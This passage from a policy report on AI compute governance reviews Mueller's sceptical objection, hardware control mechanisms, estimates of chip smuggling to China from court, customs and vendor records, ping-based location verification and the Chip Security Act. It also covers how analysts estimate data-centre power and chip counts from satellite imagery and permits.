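A regulator who counts chips is inferring what a model can do, whereas a tax collector who measured grain was measuring the thing the ruler wanted. The regulator gains little from the count once chips stop predicting capability. A militia that sold mining permits didn't have this problem, because it got its money whether or not the miner found gold. The link between chips and capability is already weakening, partly because developers now get more out of a model by using compute when they run it. Ansari (2026) points this out in *Beyond Training* and notes that existing thresholds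 count only training compute.

### Mueller's objection

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks the idea of governing AI through compute rests on a mistake about what AI is. *Rethinking AI Governance* (Mueller, 2024) describes AI as a loose label for the current uses of computing, which depend on chips, networks, data and software that people also use for everything else. On this view, governments have no separate thing called AI to control. To govern it seriously, they would have to control semiconductor production, the cloud, the internet and the writing of software, greatly harming free expression and competition.

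Mueller later applied this argument directly to AI compute, calling it "just distributed computing" and concluding that governing it would take total control of distributed computing infrastructure. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls this the strongest sceptical position in the literature. Mueller's group, the Internet Governance Project, repeated the argument after Anthropic said in June 2026 that the world should have the option of pausing frontier AI development. The group wrote in *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) that an effective pause would involve "systematic surveillance and control of ICT capabilities worldwide".

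The usual reply is that a government can regulate specialised AI chips and leave other computing alone. The US export controls did this by covering data-centre chips and exempting gaming chips. The cluster-reporting rule in Executive Order 14110 was narrower still. It applied only to clusters in a single data centre, with fast connections between machines and a capacity above 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100 chips at 990 trillion operations a second each. Heim and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale and non-AI computing, and checking the identity only of customers who buy large amounts of cloud computing directly.

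This is a good answer as long as the models that worry governments need such clusters, but some don't. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 took. A rule strict enough to cover a dangerous model of that size would also cover many harmless ones, and Heim and colleagues accept that compute is probably the wrong tool for such models. The exemption for gaming chips also becomes riskier as those chips improve. Ansari thinks the physical signs of frontier training could fade within a decade if training across many sites keeps scaling up. Mueller's description of AI compute would then be much more accurate than it is now.

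The reply also doesn't address the political part of the objection. A narrow definition of AI chips makes inspection less intrusive, but it doesn't give governments a reason to admit inspectors. The Internet Governance Project doubts that the United States, China and others would trust one another enough to stop, and sees no way to enforce a pause on a large state that refuses, even if everyone could see it cheating.

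### What officials can use now

Ansari's paper on hardware is the most systematic check on how much of the theory governments could put into practice in 2026. It sorts twenty mechanisms by purpose and rates how ready each one is. Officials could use some of them today, including cloud companies' billing records, customs data, coarse power monitoring, inspections, export controls and orders to cut off a cloud customer. A chip register and software for checking a chip's location are close to ready. Mechanisms that would count operations inside the chip, prove which training run took place or switch off a chip remotely still need research.

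Ansari cites one design for such a switch, by an engineer named Petrie. Thousands of small security blocks on the chip would each hold an allowance that falls as the chip works. Unless the owner obtains a new licence before an allowance runs out, its block would stop working and the chip would fail. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about half a percent of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. Nobody has built the design or tested it against a physical attack, and Ansari suspects that the blocks are too small to hold the necessary defences.

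The mechanisms that already work suit a government dealing with companies under its own laws. They let officials see what is going on, or have an exporter or cloud company deny access. A treaty between rivals would need ways to check and stop an owner who does not cooperate, and these mechanisms are the least developed. Nuclear inspectors have an advantage because border detectors can pick up radiation from uranium and plutonium, while a crate of chips emits no such signal. Ansari argues that treaty hardware needn't be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence. A state laboratory could open and alter a few chips, but doing this to thousands would be impractical. A state that could introduce a flaw during design or manufacture would be a more serious threat, since every chip in a production run would carry it.

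Remote switches would also give the countries that produce chips, above all the United States, power over those that import them. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a resource so easy to meter and deny tends to end up controlled by a few owners. Importing states could reasonably refuse to buy chips with remote switches if they had another supplier.

They may have one before the switches are ready. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need between eighteen months and four years to develop such controls, and another four years to deploy them widely. Work that began at the end of 2026 would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Governments can require the controls only while a few companies in allied countries make nearly all advanced chips, and in Ansari's scenarios that period ends between about 2032 and 2036. The readiness ratings and these dates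 are one researcher's reading of published work, and chip companies or intelligence agencies may be further ahead than they have said.

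## Counting chips from sales, customs and court records

Almost every advanced AI chip sold outside China depends on the same few suppliers, and each keeps records of what it ships. TSMC makes most of the processors, using ASML's lithography machines to print the circuits. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. TSMC also does most of the packaging, which joins the memory and processor in a single unit.

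An official could check one supplier's records against another's. Nvidia's H200 carries six stacks of memory and its newer B200 carries eight of the same kind, so the memory for 100,000 H200s would serve 75,000 B200s. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, used this ratio to work out how much American computing power each H200 made for China would displace. The memory supply also sets a ceiling on production. If the memory makers deliver eight million stacks in a quarter, Nvidia can't have made more than a million B200s from them.

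Lithography machines are also harder to smuggle than chips because of their size. Harithas (2024) points out in *Chip Export Control* that a lithography machine travels in about 250 crates, whereas a smuggler can carry chips in a shoe box.

### Tracing chips to their first owners

Nvidia publishes its revenue but not a list of who bought what. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the group estimates total chip sales from company revenues and typical prices, then divides them among buyers. Nvidia has said that its five largest cloud and internet customers accounted for slightly over half of its data-centre revenue in the quarter ending January 2026. Financial analysts estimate each company's share, and Epoch AI compares those shares with what the companies spent on equipment.

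Some buyers disclose enough for a stricter check. CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, reported having 250,000 of them at the end of 2024 and has since published its power capacity every quarter. Epoch AI used these figures to estimate the size of CoreWeave's fleet through 2025. It then calculated that the chips would have earned $4.93 billion at $2 or $3 an hour if customers rented them 80% of the time. CoreWeave's actual revenue was $5.1 billion.

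At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned about 71% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. CoreWeave had about 850,000 H100-equivalents and xAI about 550,000, out of a world total of roughly 20 million. Analysts with no legal powers can therefore attribute nearly four-fifths of the total to named companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributes about another 5% to Chinese companies combined, a figure that excludes smuggled chips.

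About a sixth remains, or a quarter if one counts only Nvidia's chips. Much of it probably belongs to dozens of smaller cloud companies, some of them building for governments that want their own AI capacity. This is the least known part of the market, which is a problem because most smuggled chips seem to pass through server makers and small cloud companies in Asia.

Even for the other five-sixths, the estimates show who owns the chips but not where they are or who uses them. They also count chips early, because Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a server maker, and the chips may not start running in a data centre until months later. A government could get better figures than Epoch AI by demanding sellers' order books, but it could trace chips only as far as the last seller who keeps honest records.

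### Where the records stop

In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tells Tavenner that two features of the trade help smugglers. Most AI chips sold abroad are American designs that never pass through the United States, which makes it harder for American police to intercept them. A chip may also go from designer to server maker to distributor to reseller before it reaches a user, and smugglers could divert it at any of these sales.

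Chips are expensive for their weight. In one alleged scheme, 5,600 H100s were worth about $140 million, or $25,000 each. At that price, the chips in an eight-chip server are worth $200,000. The server weighs 130 kilograms, or about 650 grams per $1,000 of chips. At the prices in Sánchez de la Sierra's study of Congo, $1,000 of coltan weighed more than ten times as much. Gold weighs far less than either for the same value.

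In the largest American case, prosecutors accuse several employees of the manufacturer Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company, which passed them on to brokers. The prosecutors allege that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025, and that the front company had no room to store or use most of what it ordered. BIS had put a hold on shipments to the front company long before the indictment became public.

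Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, came under suspicion because its chip imports appeared to exceed its inventory. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors since 2023, while Nvidia's own catalogue of Megaspeed's sites listed about 86,000. The other 50,000 or so may have gone to China, or the catalogue may have been incomplete. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, describes a network of owners behind the company who may have ties to China.

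### Two estimates of the same flow

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates how much computing power smugglers took to China by the end of 2025. A smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then be sold, so the paper estimates the total in two ways, once from the chips diverted and once from the chips resold.

Epoch AI's diversion estimate starts from indictments and news investigations, which describe about 157,000 chips with the computing power of about 282,000 H100s. The cases range from Supermicro to a student with six older chips, but Supermicro and Megaspeed account for nearly nine-tenths of the computing power. Epoch AI discounts the allegations because courts have not yet tested most of them and some chips may never have arrived. It then divides the result by the share of smuggling it thinks investigators have found.

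That share, the detection rate, is mostly a guess. Epoch AI's central value is about 25%. Its report gives the 90% interval as 10–80% in the main text but 10–60% in a footnote. The analysts drew on research showing that authorities detect about 25% of tax evasion cases and 33% of corporate fraud cases. They expected a higher detection rate than for drugs because catching one repeat offender can expose years of earlier deals.

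The rest is division. Suppose 130,000 H100-equivalents of the alleged diversion really reached China.

- If investigators found 80% of all smuggling, the total was about 160,000.
- If they found 25%, it was 520,000.
- If they found 10%, it was 1.3 million.

Epoch AI's full calculation gives a median of about 530,000 for this route, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

The resale estimate is based on vendors in China, who can legally sell these chips and advertise them. In 2024, *Wall Street Journal* reporters learned of more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25, while *The New York Times* found nearly 100 online stores. Epoch AI multiplied the number of vendors by the number of chips each might sell in a year, which it put at between 204 and 12,000, with a higher ceiling for the months in 2025 when Washington had banned a popular Chinese-market chip. It then scaled up the result,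 assuming that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such dealers. The median estimate is 700,000, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Averaging the two estimates, with more weight on diversion, gives the headline figure, a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's AI compute and a third of China's, and it exceeds the roughly 400,000 that Chinese customers had bought legally from Nvidia since 2022. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would make up most of China's AI compute.

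The true uncertainty is probably somewhat wider than the published combined interval. That interval is narrower than either of the originals, which assumes that the two methods' errors are unrelated, but the methods share some evidence. Five cases appear on both lists, and the servers that journalists saw on sale in 2025 may include some from the Supermicro case.

Two earlier estimates were lower. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, and Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk extended their work to 2025. The table shows all three estimates converted to H100-equivalents, with 90% intervals in brackets.

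| Period | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | – | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |
| Both years | – | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

The three estimates are closer on the number of chips. ChinaTalk estimates 378,000 over both years and Epoch AI 466,000, and much of the remaining difference comes from which chips they think were smuggled. Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newest generation, which do more than twice the work of an H100. The Supermicro indictment and the *Financial Times*' reporting both support this. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed much of its resale model from CNAS.

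### What customs officers wrote down

Trade statistics can point to smuggling even when no one is caught. Every shipment between two countries should be recorded twice, as an export by one and an import by the other. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

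Smugglers have good reason to lie to Malaysian customs but not to Chinese customs, because Malaysia now requires a permit to ship American AI chips onward, while a Chinese importer breaks no Chinese law by declaring them. If the missing $3.2 billion of servers resembled those in the Supermicro case, they would hold about 180,000 H100-equivalents, over a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling.

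However, customs figures can disagree for innocent reasons. Two countries may classify the same machine differently, or one may record the country where a shipment began while the other records the port it last passed through. The totals also include servers without AI chips. The mismatch is consistent with large-scale smuggling, and an investigator can use it to decide which route to examine, but it can't identify individual smuggled servers.

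The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026) reports that Malaysian officers seized 72 servers containing AI chips in June 2026. The servers had been declared as "computer components". Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports another seizure in October, of servers declared as electric components. The October shipment was worth less than half a percent of the two-year gap.

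False labels also limit what researchers can find by searching for product names. C4ADS searched trade data for shipments that named restricted Nvidia chips and found 50, worth $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months, bundled into larger contracts. These are probably the careless cases, and C4ADS thinks they greatly understate the trade.

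### Locating a chip by the speed of light

American officials have sometimes hidden tracking devices in chip shipments they thought smugglers might divert, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). That can work for a few shipments, but not for millions of chips over the years they stay in use. Location verification is an attempt to get evidence of where chips are from the chips themselves.

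The leading method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. A computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and returns it, and the server times the round trip. Since no signal travels faster than light, the distance *d* to the chip can't exceed

*d* ≤ *c* × *t* / 2

where *t* is the round-trip time and *c* is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. Each millisecond of delay therefore allows at most 150 kilometres.

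A landmark server in Singapore can check whether a chip registered in Johor, just across the water in Malaysia, is nearby by timing its reply. If the reply arrives within 3 milliseconds, the chip is at most 450 kilometres away. A chip in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 30 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip look further away, but can't speed it up enough to make a chip in Beijing appear to be in Johor.

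The bound is loose in practice because signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, cables bend and equipment adds delays. This matters little in Johor but a lot in Hanoi, which is less than 200 kilometres from the Chinese border. By this formula, a chip that answers a server in Hanoi in 2 milliseconds could be on either side of the border. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* concludes that the method is much less precise than GPS but harder to fake, and precise enough to be useful for export controls. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, GPS also works badly inside data centres.

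The key is the weak point, because someone who extracts it from a chip in China can install it in an ordinary computer in Johor, which will then answer on time. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by small physical differences in how it behaves, which would be harder to copy than a key. Their prototype recognised chips it had already measured with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

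### CSET's assessment

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), the most thorough comparison of the options, judges each method on whether it is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Roughly, an outsider should be able to confirm the result, it should be accurate enough to tell an allowed place from a forbidden one, cheating should be hard, and inspectors should be able to repeat the check later.

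The last requirement rules out more than it seems to, because an inspection establishes only where chips are on the day it takes place. One broker's $120 million order was large enough that Nvidia sent staff to check that the buyer had installed the equipment properly, yet Epoch AI lists the order's 2,400 chips among those diverted.

Feldgoise and two colleagues assessed physical inspections, inspections by post or video, inventory software, and locating chips by satellite, network connection or signal delay. Only physical inspections and signal delay, which CSET calls ping-based verification, met all four criteria. All the other methods fell short on security, and some also fell short on accuracy or on whether anyone could verify the result.

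The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate what inspections and pings would each cost and how many diverted chips each would find. Inspections didn't find more chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. This is fairly convincing evidence about relative cost because it holds across so many assumptions, but the simulation doesn't establish how pings would fare against smugglers who had spent a year preparing for them.

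CSET is cautiously positive about pings, which it expects would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, at a feasible but "non-trivial" cost. Its researchers think the shortcomings of pings have received too little attention, and Feldgoise considers it impossible to know how many smugglers the extra cost would deter. IAPS had earlier estimated that a software version would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain. That seems low for a working enforcement scheme, since someone also has to keep track of where each chip is supposed to be and follow up when one goes missing.

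CSET proposes that one body maintain that list as chips change hands, and that a certified third party run the servers so that chip companies aren't checking their own customers. In a related proposal in June 2025, CNAS suggested that BIS use its existing powers to require notice whenever a controlled chip is exported or changes owner. Such records are needed to tell whether a chip located by a ping is in the wrong place.

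A chip also has to be switched on to answer a ping, so pings would miss chips still in their boxes. In *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, Crawford (2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were being held in Hong Kong until Beijing allowed them into the mainland. Washington had begun allowing some H200 sales to China in January 2026. An H200 computes about as fast as an H100, so this stockpile is nearly as large as Epoch AI's median estimate for two years of smuggling.

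BIS would have to follow up on the leads. Today it relies on licensing and trade data, intelligence, tips, companies that report themselves and occasional visits to buyers. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the bureau's resources as "extremely constrained". Better leads would help a small staff choose where to look, but a list of 10,000 chips that have not responded, many of them just broken or unplugged, could overwhelm it.

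### The Chip Security Act

Congress is considering such a requirement. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. The bill would give the Commerce Department one year after enactment to require that exported AI chips carry a "chip security mechanism" that can reveal illegal diversion. The department could require pings, but it could also accept inspections or company statements instead.

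Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill provides only for "periodic" inspections. A company that knows when inspectors are coming can move chips in or out beforehand. Nuclear inspectors make some visits at short notice to prevent this kind of evasion.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposes the bill and has called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him in private, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays this from *MIT Technology Review*. Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine. But in December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence,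 a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres, and confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with the claim that tracking is infeasible, although a tool for willing customers doesn't have to withstand smugglers.

Trust is a more serious objection. Nvidia says it wants no back doors, kill switches or spyware in its chips, and critics worry about the privacy of whoever runs them, though a ping reveals only roughly where a chip is and nothing about what it computes. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, written by supporters of the bill, says the bill can't be read as requiring a kill switch or any mechanism that stops a chip from working outside a set area.

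A chip-tracking law may worry foreign buyers. Schneier (2025), in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, quotes a report that China's internet regulator had questioned Nvidia about alleged location tracking and remote shutdown in its H20 chips. If suspicion alone leads customers to choose other suppliers, such a law could shrink the share of the world's chips that American officials can trace.

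Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a chip's location doesn't show who is using it. A chip in Singapore may be serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. More precise tracking wouldn't solve this, because Chinese companies can rent chips abroad without moving any. Location verification can help enforce a rule about where chips go, but enforcing a rule about who uses them requires the cloud companies' records.

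The bill's prospects have improved. It is one of three chip-security measures that senators may attach to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of bills that would tighten the rules on chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Congress had not yet agreed on a final text.

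### Chips made in China

None of this applies to a chip made in a Chinese factory and bought by a Chinese company. It needs no American licence, crosses no border, and nothing requires it to respond to an American server. Epoch AI assigns all of Huawei's Ascend chips to Chinese customers as a single group. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese AI systems as lower bounds because information about them is limited, and it leaves China out of its chart of planned expansion.

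By April 2026 Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of new AI computing power, at least by the chips' rated speed, partly because Nvidia's legal sales had paused. Huawei's share of the world's supply is still small. Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory.

Huawei depends on foreign suppliers, and their records show some of what it buys, but only if the suppliers know that Huawei is the customer. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* cites allegations that Huawei obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies. If the allegations are true, TSMC's records would show the right number of chips but name the wrong buyers. As Chinese factories replace foreign suppliers, even these records will disappear, and outsiders will have to look for the data centres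 that house the chips. One of them, Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, which is the largest in the world.

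## Finding data centres from satellite images and permits

Outsiders can estimate how big Huawei's Horinger site is because anyone can buy satellite images of it. A large AI data centre produces so much heat that much of its cooling equipment usually has to stand outdoors. Analysts can count and measure that equipment to estimate how much electricity the computers inside can use, and from that estimate how many chips there are. They need no help from the owner, the chip seller or the host government.

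Satellite images are fairly cheap. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images at ten metres per pixel, which is enough to show cleared land and new roofs. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires 30 centimetres per pixel or finer. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* puts the price of commercial images at between about $15 and several hundred dollars per square kilometre.

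### Finding the site

Analysts usually start with a written clue rather than scanning satellite images at random, because many data centres look like any other large shed. The United States has no public list of planned data centres, and Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* reports that companies often operate behind holding companies for as long as they can, as Meta did with Wildcat LLC.

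Epoch AI collects leads from news stories, company announcements, social media and other databases. Its analysts first learned of Amazon data centres in Mississippi from *The New York Times*. They looked through images of Madison County, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings on it by their resemblance to an Amazon data centre in Indiana. While looking for part of a Meta data centre in an Ohio business park, they also came across Amazon and Microsoft sites.

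An AI data centre, unlike a warehouse or factory, has cooling units, backup generators and a substation close together. The cooling units are boxes with fans on top, placed around the building or on its roof. The generators, usually diesel, are plain boxes in a row along the walls. In the United States, the substation looks like a grey slab covered in metal frames and cables, but in China and the Gulf it may be indoors. A building of the same size with only lorries and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse.

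Generators also appear in permit records. Diesel exhaust pollutes the air, so American data centres normally need an air-quality permit, and many local governments put the applications online. An application may include the address, blueprints, the number of buildings, and the number and size of the generators. *The Role of Natural Gas in Google's Data Center Expansion* describes a January 2026 application for a Texas campus with 933 MW of gas turbines and 173 diesel generators that could supply another 519 MW.

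Permits describe what a company plans to build, which may differ from what satellite images show. In March 2023 Nebraska permitted 176 large generators at a data centre in Omaha. The state environment department's draft *Fact Sheet for OP25S2-008*, from 2025, lists only 81 of them as installed. Anyone relying on the original permit would have overestimated the site's backup power by a factor of two, but the permit was a good sign that the site would grow. A third building has probably opened since then, and Epoch AI expects two more. The fact sheet names Westwood Solutions LLC as the owner, while Epoch AI lists the site as Google's.

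### From cooling towers to chips

The Omaha site also shows how Epoch AI's cooling model works. The analysts studied the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to learn how much heat a unit can remove, given its type, size and fans. The first two buildings at Omaha each have seven cooling towers, and each tower has two fans 5.5 metres across. The calculation for one building follows.

1. Capacity per unit: about 15 MW of heat per tower
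2. All units: 7 × 15 MW ≈ 105 MW
3. Power for the computing equipment: 105 MW ÷ 1.33 ≈ 79 MW
4. Power for the whole building: 79 MW × 1.2 ≈ 95 MW

The third step allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. Its result, 79 MW, is Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimate of each building's IT power, the power available to the computing equipment alone. The divisor of 1.33 follows from that estimate. The 1.2 in the last step is Epoch AI's usual allowance for the overheads of big cloud companies, and it uses 1.4 for other companies.

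Nebraska's fact sheet lists the towers' capacity, which provides a check on Epoch AI's model. The towers can circulate 144,480 gallons of water a minute, enough to carry away about 212 MW of heat by a standard industry conversion. The model gives 210.5 MW. Epoch AI's caption attributes this figure to a single building with seven towers, but the state's total covers fourteen towers in two buildings, and an estimate of 79 MW per building makes sense only if the 210.5 MW also covers both.

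The generators provide another check on the site's power needs. At full load, the 81 engines burn fuel at a rate of about 590 MW, and a large diesel generator converts roughly 40% of that into electricity, or 236 MW. This is about a quarter more than the 190 MW that Epoch AI's method gives for the two buildings, which is a reasonable margin for a site that keeps some generators in reserve.

Estimating the number of chips in a building from its power requires knowing, or guessing, which chips it holds. If the company hasn't said, Epoch AI looks at which chips the owner was buying about three months before the building opened. At OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, each of the eight buildings has 103 MW of IT power, and the first probably holds Nvidia B200s. Nvidia rates the version used there at 1.2 kilowatts. Epoch AI multiplies this by about 1.74, to include the rest of the server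 and the other computing equipment, and gets 2.09 kilowatts per chip.

- Chips: 103,000 kW ÷ 2.09 kW ≈ 49,000
- Computing power: 49,000 × 2.5 ≈ 123,000 H100-equivalents

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives 127,000 for the building, because it starts from a round figure of 50,000 chips, and just over a million for the whole site.

A wrong guess about the chips can matter more than an error in the power estimate. The first three buildings at Omaha have the same IT power, but Epoch AI estimates that the first has 40,000 H100-equivalents and the third has 111,000, because it opened two years later with newer chips. The gap in computing per megawatt between countries is similar. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the Chinese site has 170 MW of IT power but only 81,000 H100-equivalents. It needs about 2.6 times as much power as Abilene for the same amount of computing.

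### How accurate the estimates are

Epoch AI tested its cooling model at sites where it had another way to estimate power, such as a known number of chips. The model's results were between 77% and 118% of these reference values. In two cases the analysts could find out the true cooling capacity, and the model was almost exactly right. They also calculate that an estimate of IT power will be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, which for an estimate of 100 MW means a true value between 71 and 140 MW.

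The range of 77% to 118% probably makes the model look more accurate than it is, because Epoch AI adjusted the model to fit the same reference data after finding larger errors. Product specifications suggest that a cooling unit's real capacity could be half or twice the prediction, depending on how the operator runs it, though Epoch AI hasn't seen errors that large in practice.

Mistaking one kind of cooling for another can cause a much bigger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the analysts first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts. They caught the mistake because that figure was unrealistic for a building of that size. They might have missed a mistake that gave a plausible figure.

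Using several sources reduces the risk. For Abilene, Epoch AI had six estimates of each building's total power, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW. In September 2026 Oracle, which owns the chips there, announced that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW in total, exactly 103 MW each. The announcement is good evidence of how many buildings were ready, but it does little to confirm the cooling model, because the 103 MW figure had come from Crusoe, the site's developer.

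Satellite images show construction better than use, so analysts rely on small signs to judge when a building has started operating. At Abilene, they noticed neatly parked cars beside the first building while construction equipment still surrounded the second. At Horinger, they looked for water vapour above the towers and for the coloured smears that spinning fans leave in the images. One Horinger building had towers but no vapour in March 2026, and a crane still stood over it, so Epoch AI didn't count it until May.

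Some of the dates are mostly extrapolation. Epoch AI counts the last two buildings at Abilene, a quarter of the site, as running from 1 November 2026 because an earlier building took seven months to start running from a similar stage. Heat would be more direct evidence that a data centre is running. Scher and Thiergart suggest using infrared satellites, since a working data centre may stay at a nearly constant temperature all day. A commercial satellite launched in March 2026 can take thermal images with 3.5-metre pixels.

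### Checking what companies say

Company announcements are often less reliable than the images. Khazna, which builds data centres in the Gulf, announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures of its 100 MW site in Ajman were complete. FAS compared this with an image from 3 April, in which the builders had not finished the foundations. The steel frame seems to have neared completion only in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but it also moved its target date from the third quarter of 2025 to December 2026 for a first phase.

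The clearest case of an aerial count leading to changes at a site is xAI's Colossus in Memphis. According to FAS, xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs from a commissioned flight had shown 35 by April 2025. After public complaints, xAI began to dismantle the extra turbines. It received approval for 15 permanent turbines in July, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

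Enforcing that limit didn't require knowing what the chips were doing, because it applied to turbines, which people could count from above. A limit on computing would have been much harder to check from above. FAS reports that Epoch AI's estimates of the site's power ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published figure of 300 MW. Some rules would need a more accurate measurement.

### How much of the world's compute analysts have found

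On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the AI compute in operation worldwide, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. It gets this figure by comparing the computing power at the sites it has found with its estimate of all the chips sold. Both numbers are uncertain, which helps explain the wide interval. In late November the database listed 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power. With cooling and other overheads, they could draw 20.4 gigawatts, nearly twice New York City's peak demand.

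These figures go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) put the share at about 15% in November 2025, when the database covered 13 sites, all in the United States. By mid-September 2026 it had reached 44% across 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Papers from 2026 still cite the 15% figure and a later one of 26%. For example, Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a review of ways to enforce an international agreement on AI, uses the 15% figure to illustrate how much current methods have found.

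Much of the other half is missing because Epoch AI leaves out most data centres that opened before 2024, looks for the largest ones first, and has only recently expanded abroad, where permits may not be public. It also thinks that many sites under 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of compute. Analysts can use chip sales to assign nearly four-fifths of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 to named companies. So for a large share of the chips, outsiders know who owns them but not which building they are in.

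### What images do not show

A satellite image doesn't show who is renting the chips. AI companies often keep secret which sites they rent. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as the user of the Omaha site but marks this as "speculative". An image also can't show whether the chips are training a new model, running an existing one or doing something else.

At the largest sites, the amount of cooling is a clue to whether a data centre is for AI, so Scher and Thiergart may be too pessimistic in doubting that satellites can tell AI data centres from other kinds. At Horinger, Epoch AI concluded that only two of the three zones had enough cooling for AI. But cooling shows only how much power the equipment could use, and large AI data centres typically average 60–80% of their capacity.

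Some sites have no obvious cooling equipment to count. Epoch AI's model doesn't cover Amazon's standard data centre, which has no visible fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of the company's own Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely. Clouds can also block the view, and the newest image may be months old. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026), which used aerial and satellite images to confirm the locations of large sites, notes that companies build so fast that some sites may not appear in the available images yet.

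In late 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images were of limited use for tracking computing power, because it is hard to tell from them how many chips a data centre has, what type they are or how much power they consume. Epoch AI has since shown that analysts can estimate power capacity fairly well, but it still has to infer the type of chip from purchases and company statements.

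How useful satellite images are also depends on who is being checked. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) looked for methods that would work even against a state determined to cheat. They propose six main layers of verification, including security features in chips, sensors in data centres and protection for whistleblowers, and treat satellite images as a less robust supplement. The standard can be lower for checking a company's claims about a site it has already announced.

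### Sites too small to stand out

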